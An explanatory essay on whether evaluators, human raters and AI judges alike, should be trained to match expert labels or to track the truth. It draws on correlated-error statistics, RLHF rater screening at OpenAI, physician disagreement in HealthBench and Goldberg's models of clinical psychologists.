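# Training evaluators to match expert labels or to track the truth

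## Two targets for training an evaluator, and how they come apart

An evaluator is a person or AI model whose job is to judge the quality or correctness of something. Examples include radiologists who read scans, referees of scientific papers, contractors who pick the better of two chatbot answers, and language models that grade proofs. Training evaluators means comparing their judgments with a reference, called the *training target*, then correcting, paying or selecting them according to how well they match it.

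A trainer can score an evaluator against expert labels or against the truth. The two scores agree when the experts are right, which they usually are. The scores differ when the experts are wrong, and the size of the difference depends on the kind of mistake. Combining the labels of a panel of experts cancels most of the mistakes that vary from expert to expert, but not the ones they share.

### Why evaluators need training

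AI developers use evaluators' judgments to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer fits a reward model to many such picks, then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The judge is now often another AI model. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI evaluators, lists reward modeling, filtering synthetic training data and comparing models head-to-head among the uses of their verdicts. Developers also use such verdicts when deciding whether a model is fit to release. If the judge is consistently wrong about something, the trained system can learn the same error. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several sources of systematic error in human feedback, including limited attention, cognitive biases and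 moral blind spots.

There are too few experts to rely on them as judges, though they would be the natural choice. *Agent-as-a-Judge* notes that manual annotation is too slow and costly for evaluation that has to run continuously while a model trains. It is also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on executives' decision tasks, rates human evaluation as the best way to assess open-ended answers, but extending the test to newer models becomes steadily less feasible because the organisation loses access to the original experts' time.

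So trainers have an expert or a panel judge only a limited set of cases. Each of those judgments is an *expert label*. Where several experts judge the same case, their majority, average or agreed verdict is the *expert consensus*. AI models or *lay raters*, people without professional training in the subject, then do most of the judging. To train or test the raters, the trainer mixes in *gold items*, which are cases with a stored answer that is treated as correct. Companies have similarly picked contract raters of chatbot answers based on their agreement with researchers. The stored answers may be wrong, however. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* says that machine-learning researchers readily assume the labels in a test set are right, and calls this assumption a fallacy.

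### What an expert label contains

For a numerical judgment, the simplest useful model has three parts:

expert label = truth + shared error + random error

*Random error* varies from expert to expert and from day to day. *Shared error*, which statisticians call bias or systematic error, occurs when most experts err in the same direction on the same case. A *blind spot* is a kind of case on which consensus is reliably wrong. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish bias from noise in the same way, and find some of each even in scientific measurement.

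Suppose specialists estimate the width of tumours from scans. On a typical tumour the profession as a whole is off by 3 mm, too wide on some kinds and too narrow on others. Individual readings scatter around the profession's average with a standard deviation of 4 mm. One specialist's mean squared error is then 3² + 4² = 25, a typical miss of 5 mm. Averaging k specialists who scatter independently divides the random variance by k and leaves the shared part alone:

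mean squared error = 3² + 4²/k

Four specialists bring the figure down to 13 and sixteen bring it to 10. No number of specialists brings it below 9.

The same arithmetic gives a way to gauge shared error in a real panel. Shared error makes up a fraction ρ of the total error variance, here 9/25 = 0.36, and ρ is also the correlation between any two specialists' errors. A panel of k is then worth only

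k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent specialists, with a ceiling of 1/ρ, or about 2.8 in this example. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived bounds of this kind for correlated sources in general. The intuition is that averaging helps when judgments fall on both sides of the truth, and heavily correlated judgments, as *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* explains, tend to fall on the same side.

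Panels of AI judges that have been measured score badly on this formula. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Panels of people scored better, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but that estimate treats annotators as interchangeable. The design also counts a mistake as the right answer if most of the annotators made it, so the figure can't be used to measure how much error people have in common.

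*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gives evidence that errors become more correlated as evaluators improve. Its main panel of ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56. Some of that overlap could come from wrong reference answers, since three judges who correctly reject a bad label look the same as three who share a blind spot. Either way, agreement among the best available judges is weaker evidence than it seems.

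Now train an evaluator to match the specialists' labels, with a penalty equal to the squared distance from the label. Its expected penalty on a given tumour is

(estimate − truth − shared error)² + random variance

The evaluator can't influence the random term, so its penalty is smallest when its estimate equals the true width plus the shared error. An evaluator that reports the true width gets an extra penalty of 9 on a typical tumour. Its penalty is 25 instead of 16 against one specialist's labels, and 10 instead of 1 against the average of sixteen specialists. A larger panel is usually a sign of better labels, but it makes the truthful evaluator look relatively worse. In yes/no cases, the evaluator similarly minimizes its penalty by answering as most experts would.

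An obvious repair is to give more weight to the better experts. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) built an algorithm that estimates each expert's accuracy and the true labels together, using the experts' labels and the features of each case. They wanted to keep a majority of novices from outvoting a lone real expert. But the algorithm assumes that experts err independently given the true label, and Raykar and colleagues concede in a footnote that this is not true in general. If most of a panel makes the same mistake, the algorithm can rate the dissenter who got it right as unreliable. In Kohli's tests, the methods of this sort that gave stable results recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

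An evaluator trained on expert labels earns the best score by absorbing the experts' shared error, but it may not do so. It has to be able to predict the error from what it sees. It can easily learn a habit of reading every blurred edge as tumour, but would struggle to learn a one-off mistake by a single panel. Pretraining can also pull the evaluator toward the truth. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* cites a 2023 finding by Burns and colleagues that large pretrained models often lean toward correct answers even when trained on low-quality labels.

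### A hundred cases and two evaluators

Suppose expert consensus is right on 90 of 100 yes/no cases. Evaluator A has learned to reproduce the consensus perfectly. Evaluator B is right on 89 of those 90 cases and on 8 of the 10 that the consensus gets wrong.

| | Right where consensus is right (90 cases) | Right where consensus is wrong (10 cases) | Agreement with consensus | Agreement with truth |
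|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| B | 89 | 8 | 91 | 97 |

B's agreement score comes from the 89 cases where B and the experts are both right and the 2 where both are wrong. A trainer who selects by agreement keeps A and rejects B, though B makes 3 mistakes to A's 10. A trainer who instead corrects B to match the experts makes nine corrections, eight of which teach B an error.

Agreement is still a decent way to screen out weak candidates. An evaluator's agreement score and true score can differ only on the 10 cases that consensus gets wrong, so they are never more than 10 points apart. A candidate who agrees with consensus on fewer than 80 cases is therefore certainly worse than A. Above 80, agreement can't settle who is better, and a trainer choosing among good candidates has to compare them in that range.

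An evaluator can score well overall and still do poorly on the rare cases that matter. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested whether AI models could check the labels in BLiMP, a benchmark that shows a language model two sentences and gives credit for preferring the acceptable one. About 20 crowd workers had judged each of 348 pairs, and on 19 pairs no more than half of them chose the sentence BLiMP labels acceptable. Three AI validators, given the same choice as the workers, agreed with the human majority on 94–95% of pairs, compared with 93% for a panel of five people. But the validators caught only 9–20% of the pairs whose labels people rejected, while a single human judge caught 47%. Approving every label without reading the pairs would have given about 94.5% agreement and caught none of the rejected labels.

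Nineteen pairs is a small sample, and dialect may explain some of the rejections. The gap was narrower on a larger set in Quebec French, where the validators caught 38–46% and one judge caught 50%. Tang and Qu also had one validator rate each sentence separately. The pairs it flagged against the human verdict were 18.9 points harder for ten other language models than the pairs it accepted. Deleting flagged pairs would therefore remove many of the items that models fail but people don't.

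The 100-case example assumes that each case has one right answer. When a question is ambiguous or raters disagree on principle, a single gold label hides a real difference of opinion. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that, in such cases, standard validation, which rewards agreement with aggregated labels, can select AI judges that perform up to 34% worse than the ones other methods select.

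### What it costs to score against the truth

If the trainer does have outcomes (what later happened or what someone later measured), how many cases would it take to see that B beats A? A common standard is a gap of two standard errors. The standard error is the typical amount by which a measured gap differs from the real one because of chance in sampling.

The efficient method gives both evaluators the same cases and analyses the difference on each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the statistics for tests of language models, and Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* recommends this paired analysis. Each case scores +1 if B is right and A is wrong, −1 if A is right and B is wrong, and 0 if they give the same answer. In the running example, these scores have probabilities of 0.08, 0.01 and 0.91. The mean score is the gap between the evaluators, the variance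 is 0.09 minus the square of that gap, and the number of cases needed is 4 × variance / gap².

If chance flips 30% of the outcomes, then in cases where A and B disagree, the recorded outcome favours the evaluator who was right only 70% of the time, and the other evaluator 30% of the time. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that labels with accuracy q multiply an expected gap by 2q − 1. Here that factor is 0.4, so a gap of 7 points becomes 2.8. The last column below uses expert consensus as the "outcome".

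| | Clean outcomes | 30% flipped at random | Expert consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap per case (B minus A) | 0.07 | 0.028 | −0.09 |
| Variance per case | 0.0851 | 0.0892 | 0.0819 |
| Cases for two standard errors | about 70 | about 450 | about 40 |
| Winner | B | B | A |

Random flips multiply the number of labels needed by about six and a half, but they don't change which evaluator wins. Consensus requires fewer labels than either kind of outcome but picks the wrong evaluator, and collecting more consensus labels only makes the trainer surer of that choice. Dorner and Hardt's analysis also covers this reversal. Their guarantee that the better classifier comes out ahead requires labels to be at least as accurate on the cases where only the better one is right as on the cases where only the worse one is right. Here the consensus label is wrong on all eight cases where only B is right, and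 right on the single case where only A is. They ask benchmark designers to make sure that labels are "truly noisy rather than biased". If that condition is met, they advise collecting one label for each of many cases rather than several for each of a few.

The figure of 70 is optimistic. A and B would disagree on only about six of those cases, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such standard error bars understate the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. Also, if the real gap is exactly two standard errors, the measured gap will be smaller than that in about half of all samples. To measure a gap of at least two standard errors four times in five, a trainer needs roughly twice as many cases, around 140 with clean outcomes and 890 with noisy ones. The total would be higher still if A and B judged separate sets of cases,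 because each set would need about 97 cases with clean outcomes or about 2,240 with noisy ones.

A trainer can collect fewer outcomes than this by running both evaluators on every case and getting outcomes only where they differ, since cases on which A and B give the same answer add nothing to the gap. That requires about 6 clean outcomes for the 70 cases, or about 41 noisy ones for the 450. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, similarly found that, when testing a single classifier at realistic error rates, surprisingly few noisy cases can equal one perfectly labeled case. Their calculation assumes that the rate of mislabeling is known and that the labeler's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. The second assumption fails for an evaluator that has learned from the labeler.

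### Three alternatives to expert labels

*Resolved outcomes* are the most direct alternative. The trainer waits to learn whether the forecast event happened or what the biopsy showed, then scores the evaluator against that outcome. The trainer can also score probability forecasts for calibration, which means checking whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

*Checkable answers* don't require waiting or anyone's opinion, because a procedure such as running code or checking a proof line by line can settle them. They exist only for tasks that someone has put into a form that a procedure can test.

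*Adversarial checks* use the design of the test to make up for not knowing the truth. In one version, the tester plants an error in a paper or an answer and so knows what a good evaluator should find, but this covers only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant. In the other version, an opponent argues back. AISI's agenda describes having one copy of a strong model point out the flaws in another copy's argument. The question is whether a less expert human judge could then tell which copy is right.

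All three usually reach the truth through some measurement, and measurements have errors too. Raykar and colleagues treat the biopsy as the gold standard that radiologists approximate, but note that sometimes even a biopsy cannot confirm whether a growth is cancer. Patients' reports of pain, an alternative target for models that read knee X-rays, are also imperfect measurements. Often the recorded outcome is a *proxy outcome*, which stands in for the thing of interest and may differ from it. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) collects examples, such as the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need and re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending.

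The error model therefore applies to outcomes as much as to experts. Guerdan and colleagues liken a measure's reliability to statistical variance and its validity to statistical bias. Errors in an unreliable outcome behave like the 30% of random flips, and more cases will overcome them. An invalid outcome has a blind spot, which an evaluator can learn in training just as A learned the experts'. Some outcomes are also missing systematically, because the decision under study determines who gets one. Courts observe re-arrest only among the defendants they release, so the record doesn't show what the others would have done. To find such problems before training starts, Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the "Oracle Test", in which one imagines a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and considers what would still be worrying about using it.

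## Contract raters of chatbot answers, selected by agreement with researchers

Companies that train chatbots usually can't score their raters against outcomes, because nobody follows up after a conversation to learn which of two summaries would have served the reader better. Instead, they have relied on the judgment of people they trust, at first their own researchers and more recently doctors, lawyers and other specialists.

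### How OpenAI trained its raters

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, at first supervised its contractors lightly, and its researchers disliked the resulting labels. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019), contractors from the labeling company Scale AI picked the best of four machine-written texts, guided by written instructions and about 100 examples that the researchers had judged. Two researchers made the same choice about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. When judging summaries of Reddit posts, researchers and contractors agreed only 46% of the time. The contractors favored copied text, preferring the first three sentences of a post to a human-written summary of it 97% of the time. The researchers called the models trained on these choices "smart copiers".

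In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to close the gap by training the raters, whom they call labelers. The procedure became stricter over the project, but it was roughly as follows.

1. The researchers compared many pairs of summaries themselves, hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then drafted instructions for a larger group.
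2. New labelers did paid practice on a shared set of pairs. On some pairs they learned at once which summary the researchers had chosen, and why.
3. Labelers who reached a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers stayed on.
4. In the real work, 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could compare labelers and show them where they differed. Now and then the researchers also did the task, to measure each labeler's agreement with them.
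5. The researchers kept good labelers for the whole project and fired the worst performers.

The practice pairs with a stored answer are gold items, and each stored answer is a researcher's opinion. The written instructions gave only part of the standard. They listed six qualities of a good summary, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and told labelers they would learn the trade-offs "through practice and feedback on our website". Stiennon and colleagues openly define their task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments".

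The training worked, as measured by agreement with researchers. On a subset of pairs, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Summaries that simply copied text from Reddit posts now did poorly, but the team had also filtered the posts and limited summary length, so training alone doesn't explain the change. On news articles, the new labelers still preferred the first three sentences to the reference summaries. The researchers checked those cases by hand and generally agreed with the labelers.

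OpenAI added a formal screening test for raters when it developed InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the test's four parts. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared both with their own labels. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate requests, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on the first two parts and a grade of 6 on the third. This process produced a team of about 40 raters.

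The researchers also hired a second group from the same suppliers without any screening, to see whether the model would please people who had not trained it, and it did. But the unscreened raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and the screened ones only 72.6%. Screening may have found people who were more alert to harmful content, which was its purpose, but it evidently didn't produce a more uniform group. Stiennon and colleagues similarly found that their reward model got no better when they left out the labels of workers with poor agreement rates. These results count somewhat against the stricter rules that Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) propose in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*. Raters would have to come within one point of the experts on at least ten practice items, using a six-point scale, and researchers would discard the data of anyone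 who later strayed too far on pre-rated checks.

### What an agreement rate can show

Suppose that one summary in each pair really is better. When two researchers disagree, exactly one of them is right. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong. Their average accuracy is therefore

share of pairs where both are right + ½ × share where they disagree

With 73% agreement, the second term is 13.5% and the first can be anything from 0 to 73%, so average accuracy is between 13.5% and 86.5%. These researchers must therefore be wrong on at least 13.5% of pairs, on average, but they could be wrong on as many as 86.5%.

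Any tighter estimate needs an assumption about shared error. If the researchers' mistakes were independent, each researcher would be right about 84% of the time, since two such researchers would agree on about 73% of pairs (0.84² + 0.16²). The labelers, who matched the researchers on 77% of pairs, would then be right about 90% of the time, making them more accurate than the researchers. That could be true, but labelers would produce the same figures if they had learned the researchers' shared leanings, including their mistakes, and had fewer quirks of their own. The gap between 77% and 73% is also smaller than its standard error, so it may be due to chance.

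Random error is easier to see. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority vote of three labelers instead of one label, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Discussion had a larger effect, with researchers agreeing about 95% of the time after talking a comparison over. Hagendorff and Fabi advise caution about that figure because psychologists have known since the 1930s that people in groups drift toward each other's answers whether or not the answers improve. Researchers can reach agreement because one points out an invented detail or because the less confident one gives way. Recording why people switched would help distinguish these cases.

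Raters can also agree closely with researchers who have asked for the wrong thing. While collecting training labels for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation they reversed the order, "since this is what we really care about". A rater who followed the first instructions perfectly would sometimes have preferred a false answer to a true but less helpful one, and would have scored well on agreement with the researchers.

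### Specialists and their checklists

By 2026, rating had become well-paid work for some professionals. Mercor, a start-up that supplies experts to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor advertises pay of $110 to $250 an hour for doctors, while the industry average for people who train AI is about $31. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reports that one recruiter's rate for a civil rights attorney reached $400 an hour, and that experts now make up 30% of participants on the British data-work platform Prolific.

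Contractors for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, still do the older kind of task, in which they read a conversation, choose the better of two answers and justify the choice. A Spanish mathematician who works there told La Nación, in *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*, that the criteria include whether the answer follows instructions, gives correct information and suits the request in tone and format. Specialists also write cases hard enough to make a model fail, correct the model's answers, and write rubrics, which are lists of things a good answer must contain or avoid. A company can use one expert's judgment many times with a rubric, because other people or an AI model can check answers against the list.

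Hiring has become more selective and more automated. Mercor says it accepts 1–2% of applicants. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, applicants to such platforms take a video interview with an AI avatar that analyses the technical depth, cadence and pace of their answers. Doing well in an interview or holding a medical licence does not show how often someone's ratings are right.

After hiring, human reviewers check the work. Longreads (2026) excerpts an account by the screenwriter Ruth Fowler, who typed rubrics into a spreadsheet-like database and queued on a round-the-clock video call to discuss tasks with a reviewer. She was on seven projects between February and April 2026, and each ended abruptly. On OpenAI projects, some with more than 10,000 contractors, using AI to do the rating gets people removed fastest, according to a worker's account in International Business Times'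 *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. The ban makes statistical sense because raters who consult the same model will share its mistakes and so agree with each other more. Agreement checks are better suited to catching raters like the contractor in the same article who admitted to sometimes choosing the worst answer on purpose.

The best-documented group of specialists worked on HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of how chatbots handle medical conversations. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote rubrics for individual conversations. One subset of the test uses 34 general criteria that several physicians validated for critical behaviour, such as sending people to emergency care.

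Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these physicians' yes/no judgments about whether an answer met a criterion. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, most of which had two graders, and the graders split on 22.5% of cases. Chance could account for much of the agreement on the rest, because physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. HealthBench's developers had reported lower agreement, from 55% to 75%, and the AI grader they tested against the physicians fell in the same range.

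Differences in how strict physicians are account for little of the disagreement. The grader's identity explains only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate of split cases by 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the 81.8% of variation not explained by the grader or the criterion to noise, in the sense used by Kahneman and colleagues. That figure is too high, because their model has no term for whether a given answer met the criterion, so the remainder also includes real differences between answers. Their rate of disagreement between pairs of physicians implies that about 60% of the variation lies between physicians judging the same answer, which is still a large share.

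In the same analysis, the odds of physicians disagreeing were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording as when it had no uncertainty. Supplying the missing details should therefore make labels more consistent, though the gain might be small, since this factor explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Uncertainty in the medicine itself didn't change the odds, which is harder to interpret. Physicians may agree on how a chatbot should talk about open medical questions, or they may have learned the same answers to them, and either would make their labels consistent.

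Newer medical tests judge AI graders by whether they grade like a physician. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians independently marked answers to 159 items. The researchers scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth physician settling any split. They counted the AI grader as acceptable if its score was no lower than the bottom quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the 95% confidence interval around its score included the physicians' average. The second condition is easier to meet on a smaller test, because the interval is wider. *LiveMedBench* (2026) labels one physician the "Ground Truth" and the other the "Predictor". Swapping them leaves the score unchanged, as the paper notes, so the score can't show which physician is right.

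### The same method in offices and schools

Industrial psychologists had been training people this way for decades. In *frame-of-reference training*, managers learn to rate employees by a common standard. The trainer explains the dimensions of the job and what good and bad behaviour looks like on each. Trainees then rate recorded or written examples of people at work, and the trainer tells them how far their ratings were from the "true scores". The true scores are the average ratings of an expert panel, whose members typically have more time and information than an ordinary rater. Researchers in this field call a rater "accurate" if their ratings are close to the panel's.

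The training reliably improves that kind of accuracy. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis found an average gain of 0.83 standard deviations. Roch and colleagues' 2012 update, with more than four times as many studies, found a gain of 0.50, which would place the average trained rater above about 69% of untrained ones. Both figures would be the same even if the panel had passed on a bias to the raters along with its skill.

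There is much less evidence that the ratings also predict later performance better. Schleicher and colleagues tested the training in 2002 in an assessment centre, where assessors watch candidates do simulated work. They reported that it improved criterion-related validity, the correlation between the ratings and a measure of performance outside the exercises. This is the right kind of test, but it is one study, and the outside measure in this field is often a supervisor's rating, itself an expert label.

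In a 2016 study, Yigal Attali gave people with little or no scoring experience 20 essays to score and showed them the correct score immediately after each one. The same session served as the qualifying test, and the people who passed went on to score further essays about as well as experienced raters. The 20 examples may have taught them the scale, or the test may have selected people who already read essays the way examiners do. In programs like this one, the correct score is the one experienced scorers have settled on, so the study doesn't show whether either group could identify the better writers by some other measure.

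Even thorough training can fail to produce agreement when the subject is harder. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) studied ratings of mathematics lessons in about fifty American schools. The 63 raters had mathematical backgrounds, had passed certification exams and met every two weeks to keep their scoring consistent. Yet when two of them rated the same lesson, their scores on the rubric's 13 items correlated at only 0.19 to 0.47. On the four items he examined most closely, Hardy estimated that 9% to 15% of the variation in ratings reflected lasting differences between teachers, rather than the particular lesson or rater. By the usual formula for averaging, a school would need roughly 23 to 40 ratings of a teacher, each by a new rater watching a new lesson, to reach a reliability of 0.8. American schools use ratings of this kind in high-stakes evaluations of teachers.

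Hardy compared human raters with language models trained on these ratings. On the quality of teachers' explanations, a model's scores correlated with a human rater's at 0.46, while two human raters' scores correlated at 0.27, so the models did better than people by the standard measure. But lasting differences between teachers accounted for an estimated 15% of the variation in the human ratings and 0% in the models'. The models had learned to predict raters' scores for a lesson without learning anything stable about which teachers explain mathematics well. Hardy also found racial biases in both the human and the model ratings, which the usual agreement figures had hidden.

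### When agreement is the standard

The case against expert labels depends on there being a fact that experts can get wrong. For much of what chatbot raters judge, that is doubtful. If nearly every competent reader finds a message curt, no later discovery could show that it was warm. The same goes for whether a joke suits a wedding speech, or whether an essay deserves a 4 on a scale that examiners invented. Ziegler and colleagues make a related point when they say their own task has no "unambiguous ground truth". On this view, agreement among competent people makes a label correct, so shared error is impossible and only random error remains. More raters then always help, and an evaluator who departs from a large, careful consensus is mistaken.

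This is a good argument, and it is mostly right for tone and style. But it justifies relying only on agreement among the people whose standard is being applied, and researchers at an AI company are rarely those people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters didn't write the requests and could misread what the user wanted. If a good summary is one that ordinary readers would agree on, then a researcher's label is a measurement of that agreement, and researchers as a group can be wrong about it. They might, for instance, prefer terser summaries than most readers do. The error model from the previous section applies again, with "what readers would agree on" in place of the truth, and researchers can find the error by asking readers.

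How the agreement came about also matters. Stiennon and colleagues found that their model had learned to write longer summaries, and that its lead over the human-written ones shrank by about five percentage points after they controlled for length. Part of that preference may be sound, since a longer summary can cover more, but part may come from raters taking length as a sign of quality. If they would disown that reasoning once someone pointed it out, they were wrong by their own standard. Haste has similar effects. One contractor told Bianet that a client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. If a rater would take back a verdict after another five minutes, it is weak evidence of what competent people think.

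The defence fails most clearly where a label mixes taste with fact. The instructions for comparing summaries include accuracy alongside clarity and style, and the Outlier criteria include correct information alongside tone. A summary that invents a detail is inaccurate even if every rater misses it, and anyone can check it against the post. A single overall preference hides such misses. Trainers would do better to record the factual part separately, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they had raters mark made-up facts in a yes/no field. They can then test that field against the source text, or with planted errors, and rely on the raters' consensus only for tone.

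Using a label to make a decision can also give it a right answer that it didn't have before. An employer is entitled to define good service and train managers to recognise it. But once the employer uses those ratings to decide promotions, they become forecasts of who will do well in the next job, and the panel that set the true scores may be bad at predicting that. An essay score also becomes a forecast when a college uses it to decide who can skip the writing course.

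Medical rubrics combine these problems. Two careful readers can check the text and agree on whether an answer told the user to go to an emergency room. Whether people with those symptoms should go depends on what happens to them if they stay home. The HealthBench physicians' consensus is probably the best guide to that question that a chatbot developer can get, but if the physicians all send the wrong patients to the emergency room, agreement among graders won't reveal the mistake.

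## Clinical psychologists and the statistical models fitted to their judgments

To find out whether experts share an error, a researcher needs their judgments and an outcome for the same cases. In the 1950s the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected both for 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. He had 29 clinical psychologists judge, from personality-test results alone, whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. At the time, "psychotic" meant that a patient had lost contact with reality, and "neurotic" meant that a patient was disturbed but still in touch with it. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg used these data to test whether a statistical model trained only on an expert's judgments could be more accurate than the expert.

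### Twenty-nine psychologists and their copies

The test, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), is a questionnaire that turns a patient's answers into a profile of 11 scores on scales such as depression and paranoia. Each psychologist rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The true answer was the diagnosis made by the clinic that treated the patient. Clinic staff based the diagnosis mainly on the patient's past and present behaviour, and diagnosed 47% of patients with psychosis and the rest with neurosis.

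In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings. Each model was a weighted sum of the 11 scores, with weights chosen to predict that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. The fitting did not use the diagnoses, so this is a simple case of training to expert labels. Goldberg then compared the *validity* of each psychologist's ratings with that of the model's ratings. Validity is the correlation between ratings and the clinics' diagnoses.

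| | Validity |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Model of the 29 psychologists' average rating | 0.33 |
| Average rating of the 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Model fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

Twenty-five of the 29 models were more valid than the psychologists they were fitted to, though usually by only a few hundredths. When Goldberg fitted the models using a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the other nine-tenths, they were still more valid than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

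The model fitted to the diagnoses did much better than the copies. Its score is slightly inflated because Goldberg tested it on the same patients he had fitted it to. But Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, fitted a simpler five-scale formula to the diagnoses of a separate set of patients, and that formula scored 0.44 on Meehl's 861 patients.

### Why a copy can beat its original

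The usual explanation comes from the *lens model*, a framework in which a judge sees the outcome only through a set of cues, here the 11 scores. In 1964 psychologists worked out an equation that splits a judge's validity into parts:

judge's validity = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- **Re** is the correlation between the outcome and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it. It measures how predictable the outcome is.
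- **Rs** is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum that best predicts those ratings. It measures how consistently the judge applies a rule of this kind.
- **G** is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues in the right proportions.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained in the outcome and in the ratings. It is positive if the judge notices something true that no weighted sum can express.

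A copy applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency and drops everything else, so its validity is G·Re. If Re = 0.5, G = 0.8, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0, the judge's validity is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28, the copy's is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and a model fitted to the outcome reaches 0.50. The gain from 0.28 to 0.40 comes from removing random error, such as the effects of fatigue or distraction, which is also why AI models can outperform the labels they learn from. The gap between 0.40 and 0.50 comes from the judge's wrong weights, which the copy reproduces.

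The judge can still be more accurate than the copy if C is large enough. In this example, C would have to exceed about 0.19, because the copy gains 0.12 from consistency and loses 0.62 × C by ignoring the rest of the judge's thinking.

For Meehl's psychologists, the average values were G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77 and C = 0.08. Perfect consistency raised the weighted-sum part of their validity from 0.24 to 0.31, but copying also removed the second term, which had contributed about 0.045. The copies were therefore only slightly more valid than the psychologists. Copying did not improve on the averaged judgments of all 29 psychologists because averaging had already removed most of the random error.

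Ganzach's 1998 paper identifies two rules that the psychologists tended to follow but the fitted models left out. The psychologists gave extra weight to the highest of the psychotic scales, so a patient with one very high score and one low score looked more psychotic to them than a patient with two moderate scores. They treated the neurotic scales in a similar way. When Ganzach added both rules to the five-scale formula, its validity rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46, which shows that the psychologists were using some valid information that a weighted sum couldn't represent.

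### The error the psychologists shared

By Goldberg's figures, the psychologists had most of their weighting error in common. A typical model of one psychologist fell 0.15 short of the model fitted to the diagnoses, and a model of all 29 psychologists' average rating fell 0.13 short. Pooling therefore removed only about 0.02 of the shortfall. In a 1965 book that Goldberg quotes, Cronbach and Gleser had warned that a model of several judges would keep any misconceptions the judges shared.

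Ganzach (2000), in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, identified the misconception. He grouped the scales into a psychotic dimension, a neurotic dimension and a smaller one for defensive answering. The psychotic dimension counted 5.4 times as much as the neurotic one in the psychologists' consensus, but only 1.3 times as much in the clinics' diagnoses. High neurotic scores are evidence against psychosis, but six of the 29 psychologists treated them as evidence for it, and even those who had the direction right gave them too little weight. The psychologists who used the neurotic scales best were the most accurate.

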